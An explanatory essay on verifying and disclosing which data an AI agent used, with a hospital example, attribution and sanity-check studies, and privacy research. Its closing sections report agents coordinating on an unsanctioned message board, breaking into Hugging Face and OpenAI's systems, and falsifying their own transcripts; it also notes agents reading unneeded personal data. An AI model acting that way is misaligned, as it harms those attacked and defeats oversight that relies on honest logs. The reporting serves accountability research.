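Sampling doesn't work if nobody can get the missing reports, and it's a poor way to find something rare, such as the few reports of a faulty infusion pump. The Future Society & IEEE's *Model Protocol for Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023) gives lawyers separate guidance on testing the steps that exclude documents and on choosing sample sizes.

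### Removing or changing inputs

None of these checks shows that the data the system received affected its answer. To find that out, the reviewer has to change the data and rerun the analysis.

To check a calculation, the reviewer can alter a block of records in a copy of the data and rerun it. Suppose 500 of the 7,600 reports come from ward W02 and ten of those are severe. She changes the extra days to ten in all 500, which makes another 490 reports severe, so the rate should rise from 2% to 8.4%. If the rate doesn't change, the system isn't using those reports, whatever the log shows. If it rises to only 5.2%, half of the changes had no effect. She would learn almost nothing by removing one report at a time, because no single report moves the rate by more than about 0.01 percentage points.

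The reviewer should first run the unchanged copy several times. An agent may give slightly different answers to the same question, and she needs to know how large those differences are before she attributes a different answer to the data.

With text, removing one passage may change the answer completely, so it makes sense to ask which passages mattered. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, called this problem *context attribution* and proposed a method that later work has built on:

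1. Split the text into parts, usually sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of the sentences and measure how probable the model's original answer is without them.
3. Repeat this with different random selections.
4. Fit a simple formula that predicts the probability from which sentences were present. Each sentence's weight in the formula is its score.

In one example, a model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. Removing the sentences one by one would have taken 98 runs. ContextCite needed 32, because only a few sentences usually matter and its formula sets most of the weights to zero. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer.

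ContextCite's scores measure which parts of a text caused a statement, and these may not be the parts that support it. For example, if a model misreads "no sign of a fracture" and writes that the patient had a fracture, a search for supporting evidence finds nothing, but ContextCite should find the misread sentence. The method also ranked hidden malicious instructions as the most influential part of a text in more than 95% of tests.

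### How accurate are these methods?

Several groups have since tried to make attribution faster or more precise. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compared ContextCite with three later methods on the same models. The table gives the results for the largest model, Qwen3-32B. The first score, measured on questions that require several documents, is the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing random passages. The second, measured on cybersecurity questions with six passages each, would be 1 if the method's top three passages supplied everything the model gained from the text and removing them eliminated that gain.

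| Method | How it works | Predicting the effect of removals | Finding the passages that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Random removals and a simple formula | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| AttriBoT | Faster approximation of removing one passage at a time | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| TracLLM | Search through a long text, combined with removals | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| TokenShapley | Scores for single tokens | 0.11 | 0.45 |

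No method is best on both measures. Trinh and colleagues point out that the first measure favours ContextCite, which is designed to predict it. TracLLM's top three passages were enough to recover the model's whole gain from the text, but removing them reduced that gain by only 44%, because the other three passages contained much of the same information. This is a general weakness of removal tests. If two incident reports describe the same fall, removing either one may change nothing, even though the answer depends on having at least one.

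A model may also have learned the content during training. To test this, Trinh and colleagues trained the models on some of the cybersecurity material, then gave them passages from it mixed with passages they had not been trained on. The training changed which passages the methods ranked highest. When the researchers adapted the methods to identify which passages the model had already learned, the best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A low score can therefore mean either that a passage was irrelevant or that the model had already learned its content. This matters more for published studies than for private hospital reports, which are unlikely to be in a model's training data.

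The computing required is another obstacle. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) estimate the effect of removing each token. The number of runs this takes depends on the accuracy required, not on the length of the text, and halving the permitted error slightly more than doubles it. They proved that no method of the same general type can do much better. Their guarantee assumes that the model responds smoothly when parts of the text gradually fade out, an assumption they checked only on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Their method needs access to the model's internal calculations, and ContextCite needs the probabilities of the model's words. A reviewer who has only a chat window can't use either, so she has to remove text by hand and compare the answers.

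Researchers are now applying the idea to agents. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) divides a run into the user's request, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls, their results and its memory, so that each part can be scored. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) provides 1,351 annotated runs for testing such methods. Removing a part is harder with agents because an agent that receives a different result at step 3 may do something entirely different at step 4.

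*TRACER* (2026), which trains agents to decide how much of each tool's output to keep, measures how restoring a tool's output affects a run. It saves the agent's state and replays the run twice from that point, once with the shortened outputs and once with one tool's output restored in full. It repeats each pair with three matched random seeds, so that chance affects both versions alike. The system's predictions of the effect had a correlation of 0.66 with the measured effect and were right about its direction 84% of the time. That's good enough to choose which outputs to examine first, but a reviewer who needs to be sure about one of them should replay the run.

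### Would the agent say the same about scrambled data?

An agent may reach a conclusion that has little to do with the data it was given. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, test for this by giving the agent a table in which they have shuffled each column separately. This keeps all the values but destroys any relationship between columns. An agent asked whether night shifts have more severe falls should find no support for it in the shuffled table.

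They gave GPT-5.2-Codex 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, and had it answer on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). They also made small changes that shouldn't affect a competent analyst, such as adding irrelevant columns, replacing the column names or telling the agent which answer they expected. For each dataset they collected 100 answers from the real data and 100 from the shuffled data.

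The *Yes check* tests whether the average answer on the real data is clearly above 50. The *Overlap check* measures how similar the two sets of answers are, from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical), and the dataset passes if the score is below 0.2.

| | Passes the Overlap check | Fails the Overlap check |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the Yes check | 5 datasets: the "yes" is stable | 1 dataset: the "yes" may not come from the data |
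| Fails the Yes check | None: would mean some signal, but too little for a "yes" | 5 datasets: no evidence for a "yes" |

The dataset that passed only the Yes check was about schools. Its average answer was 55.8, slightly higher than the 53.5 for a dataset on mortgages that passed both checks. A reviewer who looked only at these averages would have wrongly trusted the schools dataset more, even though its answers overlapped more with the answers from shuffled data (0.28, against 0.10 for mortgages).

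All 11 datasets produced a "yes" in at least one run, including the six that failed a check. On the shuffled data, the agent sometimes reported a strong relationship because it misunderstood statistical significance, or tried several tests and relied on the most favourable one.

Asking the agent how sure it was was not an adequate substitute for the checks. A second agent read each analysis and estimated how many of 100 similar runs would give a more positive answer. Its estimates correlated with the actual figure at only 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data.

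The full procedure takes 200 runs per question. Five runs on the real data would have given the same verdict for most datasets, but the three most ambiguous ones needed far more. Rewolinski and colleagues tested mainly one agent, and its training data may have included some of these published datasets.

The checks are also of limited use for finding out which data an agent used. An agent that used 7,600 of 10,000 reports could pass both, since they test whether it responds to the data it has. Shuffling can't test the hospital's 2%, because reordering the column doesn't change the number of severe cases. Shuffling would suit a follow-up question about whether severity depends on the ward or the time of day.

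### A scope statement that a reviewer can check

The hospital can now replace "the incident reports were analysed" with a statement in which each line is supported by a check. The dates and test results in this example are invented. If nobody has done the check for a line, the hospital should mark that line as unverified.

| Line in the scope statement | Check that verifies it |
|---|---|
| The question covers all 10,000 incident reports filed from 1 January to 31 December 2025. | Count in the incident-reporting system, by month and ward |
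| The export lacked 600 reports, and the AI system did not load a further 1,400. | Comparison of report numbers; rows returned in the execution log |
| It excluded 400 reports with no entry for extra days and used the remaining 7,600 (76%). | Count of distinct report numbers before and after the filter |
| "Severe" means at least three extra days in hospital. | Filter in the log; planted report with exactly three days |
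| It did not read the nurses' descriptions. | Columns named in the log; changing the descriptions in a copy leaves the result the same |
| It used the version of each report current on 1 March 2026. | Provenance record of the export; comparison with some amended reports |
| In a test copy, it found 15 of 20 planted severe reports and missed the five at the end of the file. | List of the planted reports and their positions |
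| Changing the entries for ward W02 in a copy raised the rate to 8.4%, as expected. | Rerun on the altered copy |
| Of the reports used, 152 (2.0%) were severe. | Recalculation from the 7,600 reports; nurse's review of 300 that the system classified as not severe |
| A random 300 of the 2,400 unused reports included 15 severe cases, so the rate for all 10,000 is probably between 2.2% and 3.5%. | Nurse's classification of the sample, with the report numbers |

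## How much should be disclosed, and to whom?

The hospital's scope statement fits on one page, but the execution log behind it may run to thousands of lines, some containing patients' names. People who agree that an analysis should disclose its scope can still disagree about what to do with the log. The hospital could publish the log, show it only to an auditor, or rely on the scope statement alone.

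### The case for publishing everything

A summary contains only what its writer knew and chose to include. If a system doesn't detect that its loader stopped early, it can't report this in a scope statement, but the log will still show 8,000 rows loaded from a file of 9,400. Publishing the logs, code and prompts also means nobody has to guess what a reviewer will want to check. ProPublica found the 10,000-character limit in the VA's contract script because it had the code.

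Bertran and colleagues want authors to publish their prompts, code and data, along with many alternative analyses, so that readers can see what instructions the agent had. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, similarly argues that two models with similar pass rates on safety tests may differ in how safe they are, because a pass rate doesn't show how a model achieved it. The hospital's 2% has the same limitation, since one system could reach it from 7,600 incident reports and another from 300.

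The best evidence for this position is that an AI auditor judged research papers much more accurately once it had the logs and code.

### The case for a short statement

Publishing a log does little good if nobody reads it. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued that compulsory disclosures mostly fail, partly because they are too long and there are too many of them. A reviewer who sees "7,600 of 10,000" at the top of a page will probably ask about the other 2,400. In a log, those two numbers might be 3,000 lines apart, and an organisation that wanted to hide the gap could publish the whole log and truthfully say it had disclosed the gap.

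A short statement also makes its author responsible for a specific claim, such as "This analysis used 7,600 of 10,000 incident reports," which is either true or false. A reviewer who gets only a folder of logs has to work out the coverage herself and may get it wrong. Even AI auditors, which don't get tired, can overlook the right number, as three of six did with the star dataset.

None of this proves that short disclosures work better. The auditor experiment had no version with a five-line scope statement, and it tested a model rather than people. A short statement may be most useful to human reviewers and a full log to AI reviewers, but that is a guess.

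### The case for showing the records only to an auditor

An execution log that stores what each query returned is a second copy of the data. The hospital's log would describe patients' injuries and name the nurses who reported them. A company's log might reveal its prices or how its software works. An auditor can examine such records without making them public. The EU Court of Justice took a similar approach to trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

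METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wants AI companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct or at least review those investigations, according to the news site The Decoder.

The public then has to trust the auditor, and the auditor has to keep the records safe. METR (2026) disclosed that hackers had targeted it in May, apparently for money and possibly to get access to advanced AI models. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query the database behind its public transcript viewer, and a bug could have let outsiders reach unpublished evaluation data. An auditor who examines records on the owner's premises takes on less of this risk but has less time with them.

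The three positions are easier to combine than their supporters imply. The hospital can publish the short statement, keep the log, and let an auditor compare the two. The remaining disagreements are over which lines the statement must contain and who chooses the auditor.

### Good reasons to use less data

Disclosure rules shouldn't push analysts to read everything. European data protection law, for example, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose, which is known as *data minimisation*. To calculate its share of severe cases, the hospital needs report numbers, dates, wards and extra days, but not home addresses. The data must also be adequate, so minimisation is usually a better argument for leaving out fields than for leaving out records. Data that lacks a quarter of the incident reports may not be adequate for a question about all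 of them.

Another reason to limit disclosure is that irrelevant information can bias the person who sees it. Itiel Dror and colleagues showed this in a small experiment, *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications* (2006). Each of five fingerprint experts received a pair of prints that they had judged to match years earlier, but was told that it was a pair the FBI had famously mistaken for a match. Four of the five no longer called their pair a match. For the same reason, a nurse who classifies the hospital's incident reports should not know which ward manager is under investigation.

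However, hiding a trait from the analyst can make discrimination harder to detect. Obermeyer and colleagues needed data on race to show that software underestimated the needs of Black patients. The hospital can withhold such a field from the analysis but keep it for whoever checks the result.

People usually review only a sample because reading everything would take too long. A nurse who can read 300 incident reports in 15 hours would need 500 hours to read all 10,000.

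### Agents that read more than they need

Agents don't reliably limit themselves in this way. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 1,182 invented office tasks in fields such as health care, finance and education. Each agent acted as an assistant handling a harmless request, and nobody tried to trick it. It had eight tools for searching records, opening files and sending messages, and could take up to six steps.

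In one task, the agent had to report a patient's blood glucose and one related laboratory value. It could ask the database for only those two fields or for every field, which would also return the patient's national identity number and home address. In other tasks, agents could be tempted by an unrelated staff roster, a file of passwords, records from the wrong dates, or a document marked confidential.

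Before testing any agent, the researchers wrote down the minimum data each task required. An item was necessary only if the agent could not complete the task correctly without it. They then listed personal details outside that minimum and checked whether any appeared in what the tools returned.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Tasks in which the agent received unnecessary personal data |
|---|---|---|
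| Llama-3.2-3B | 54% | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 71% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 16% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86% | 21% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 28% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 52% |

The last column shows the percentage of tasks in which the agent read sensitive data it didn't need. A task counts the same whether the agent read a single home address or a complete medical file, so 52% doesn't mean that half of what Claude Sonnet 4 read was unnecessary. A request that returned nothing sensitive doesn't count. A task can count even if the agent reveals the data to no one. In the glucose task, for example, Claude Sonnet 4's answer gave only the two laboratory values.

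Agents that give up early rarely collect much data, which makes the weakest models look better than they should. Among completed tasks only, the rate of unnecessary collection ranged from 8% to 54%. Agents that completed more tasks generally collected more unnecessary data, but GPT-5.1 completed nearly as many as Claude Sonnet 4 at well under half the rate, so an agent doesn't need to collect that much unnecessary data to be competent.

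Instructions helped somewhat. When Zhang and colleagues told five of the agents to protect specific kinds of personal data, GPT-5.1's rate fell from 21% to 12% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 48% to 36%. No agent's rate fell by as much as half. The researchers therefore also recommend controls that act before the data reaches the agent, such as tools that return only approved fields. They want the owner of the work, not the agent, to set the minimum scope together with a privacy reviewer or someone who knows the field.

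Their strict definition of necessary data excludes anything that would only confirm an answer or add context. In one task, a university asked for a student's probation report, a prepared summary in a Word file. The agent also accessed the raw records behind it, which included details of the student's ADHD. A privacy officer would object to this, but an auditor might say that the agent had sensibly checked the summary against its source. Both would have a point, so the university would have to decide in advance which concern mattered more.

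The results are weak evidence about an analysis like the hospital's. Many of the tasks concern a single person's record, whereas the hospital needs thousands of reports. An agent could collect too much in one situation and too little in the other. The models are also from 2025 or earlier.

### One record can reveal both faults

The hospital's agent could make both mistakes in one query if it asked for every field in the export and the loader then stopped early.

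| | Needed from the export | Returned to the agent | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | 9,400 | 8,000 | Too few |
| Fields | Report number, date, ward, extra days | All 25, including patients' names and addresses | Too many |

The final report would not show that reports were missing or that the system had received addresses it did not need. Coverage would show only the missing reports, because the system never used the addresses. A scope statement therefore needs a line for personal data that the system received but did not need.

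The logs in PrivacyPeek store the name of each tool, the fields the agent asked for and everything the tool returned. The hospital could instead log the field names and the number of rows without the values. That would reveal both faults, and the hospital could show this log to far more people than one containing patients' details. But a reviewer could not tell from it that the system had misread "12" as "1", so the hospital would still need to keep the original data for an auditor.

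### Disclosing an exclusion without revealing it

Sometimes an analyst has to leave out records and can't show them to readers. Suppose the hospital's legal department withholds 200 of the 10,000 incident reports because patients have sued. The hospital could disclose this in several ways.

| Disclosure | Example | What a reader can't verify |
|---|---|---|
| Count and reason | "We excluded 200 reports because of legal claims" | Whether the reason applies to all 200, and how many are severe |
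| Categories | "They include 120 falls and 80 medication errors" | Whether the hospital categorised them correctly |
| Check by a third party | "An outside auditor read all 200 and classified 30 as severe" | The auditor's judgement, and whether she received every report |

Disclosing how many reports were left out lets readers work out how much they could change the result. If an analysis covers 9,800 of 10,000 reports, the missing 200 leave a range of only two percentage points for the true rate, whatever they contain. Disclosing why they were left out helps readers judge which end of that range is more likely. If the reports were left out because the patients are suing, for example, those patients have probably suffered more harm than most.

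Detailed counts can expose confidential information. "One report from ward W04 in October, excluded because of a legal claim" would reveal to everyone on the ward whose report it was. The hospital could combine several wards or write "fewer than five", but then readers could no longer check that the counts add up exactly.

If even the number is secret, as it may be for an intelligence agency, a reader can't calculate a range and must rely entirely on a third party. The organisation can make later tampering detectable by publishing a *hash* of the withheld files, a short code that will no longer match if anyone changes them. An auditor can then confirm that she has the same files that existed on the day of the analysis, but not that those files were complete.

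### What METR's investigators received

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' behaviour on its premises for a total of six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

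The investigators worked from a copy of the message board and from transcripts of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. They received these in stages.

| Visit | Transcripts | Entries from the message board | Share of the agents' activity in the transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | Unknown at the time |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | Roughly 30% |
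| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | A little over 90% |

The investigators could estimate these shares because the message board gave them a list that did not depend on the transcripts. In August they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the author of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. When the investigators repeated the test on the final set with a new sample, they traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent whose transcript they had. Some activity was still missing because transcripts had lost sections or ended early.

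The investigators had stated this gap in the draft they wrote after their second visit, and OpenAI invited them back to address it. The new transcripts changed the findings. The investigators learned only on this third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. In one case, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript contains "SPOOFTEST". They found falsification in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. This weakens the case for relying on full logs alone, since a log is trustworthy only if the agent can't interfere with it.

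### What OpenAI withheld and what nobody read

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The agreed scope did not cover the agents' earlier use of message boards during training or their later break-in to OpenAI's systems. The investigators also could not question the internal model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to it either.

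OpenAI said the transcripts it supplied were unredacted, and the investigators noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. But OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version of their report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty to be published. Some of the others appear as paraphrases in curly brackets. A note in square brackets marks where OpenAI removed details of how it trained and used the internal model. The investigators state on the first page that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted. Readers know roughly where the main cuts are and why OpenAI made them, but have to trust the investigators about what was important.

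That trust is reasonable but has limits. The investigators took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. They stand by their conclusions, but they write that they knew a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some decisions during drafting and redaction.

The investigators had access to the records, but many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so they had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol search them and write up the results rather than reading them all themselves. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators ran twelve searches of the full set for particular behaviours. For three of these, including one for agents evading security checks, they did not have time to read and use much of the analysis.

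One AI analyst missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice of reviewer, because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. The investigators saw no specific case of it lying but were not confident they would have caught one. They add that, without AI, a similar investigation would have been impossible in the time they had.

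Greenblatt (2026) published a five-minute summary under the same title. It gives the number of transcripts and lists what was out of scope, which is more than many summaries do. But it leaves out that AI did most of the reading and that OpenAI could redact the report. It also misstates the period OpenAI defined, giving 7 to 13 July instead of 26 June to 13 July. The error makes little difference because nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later, but a reader could find it only by opening the long version.
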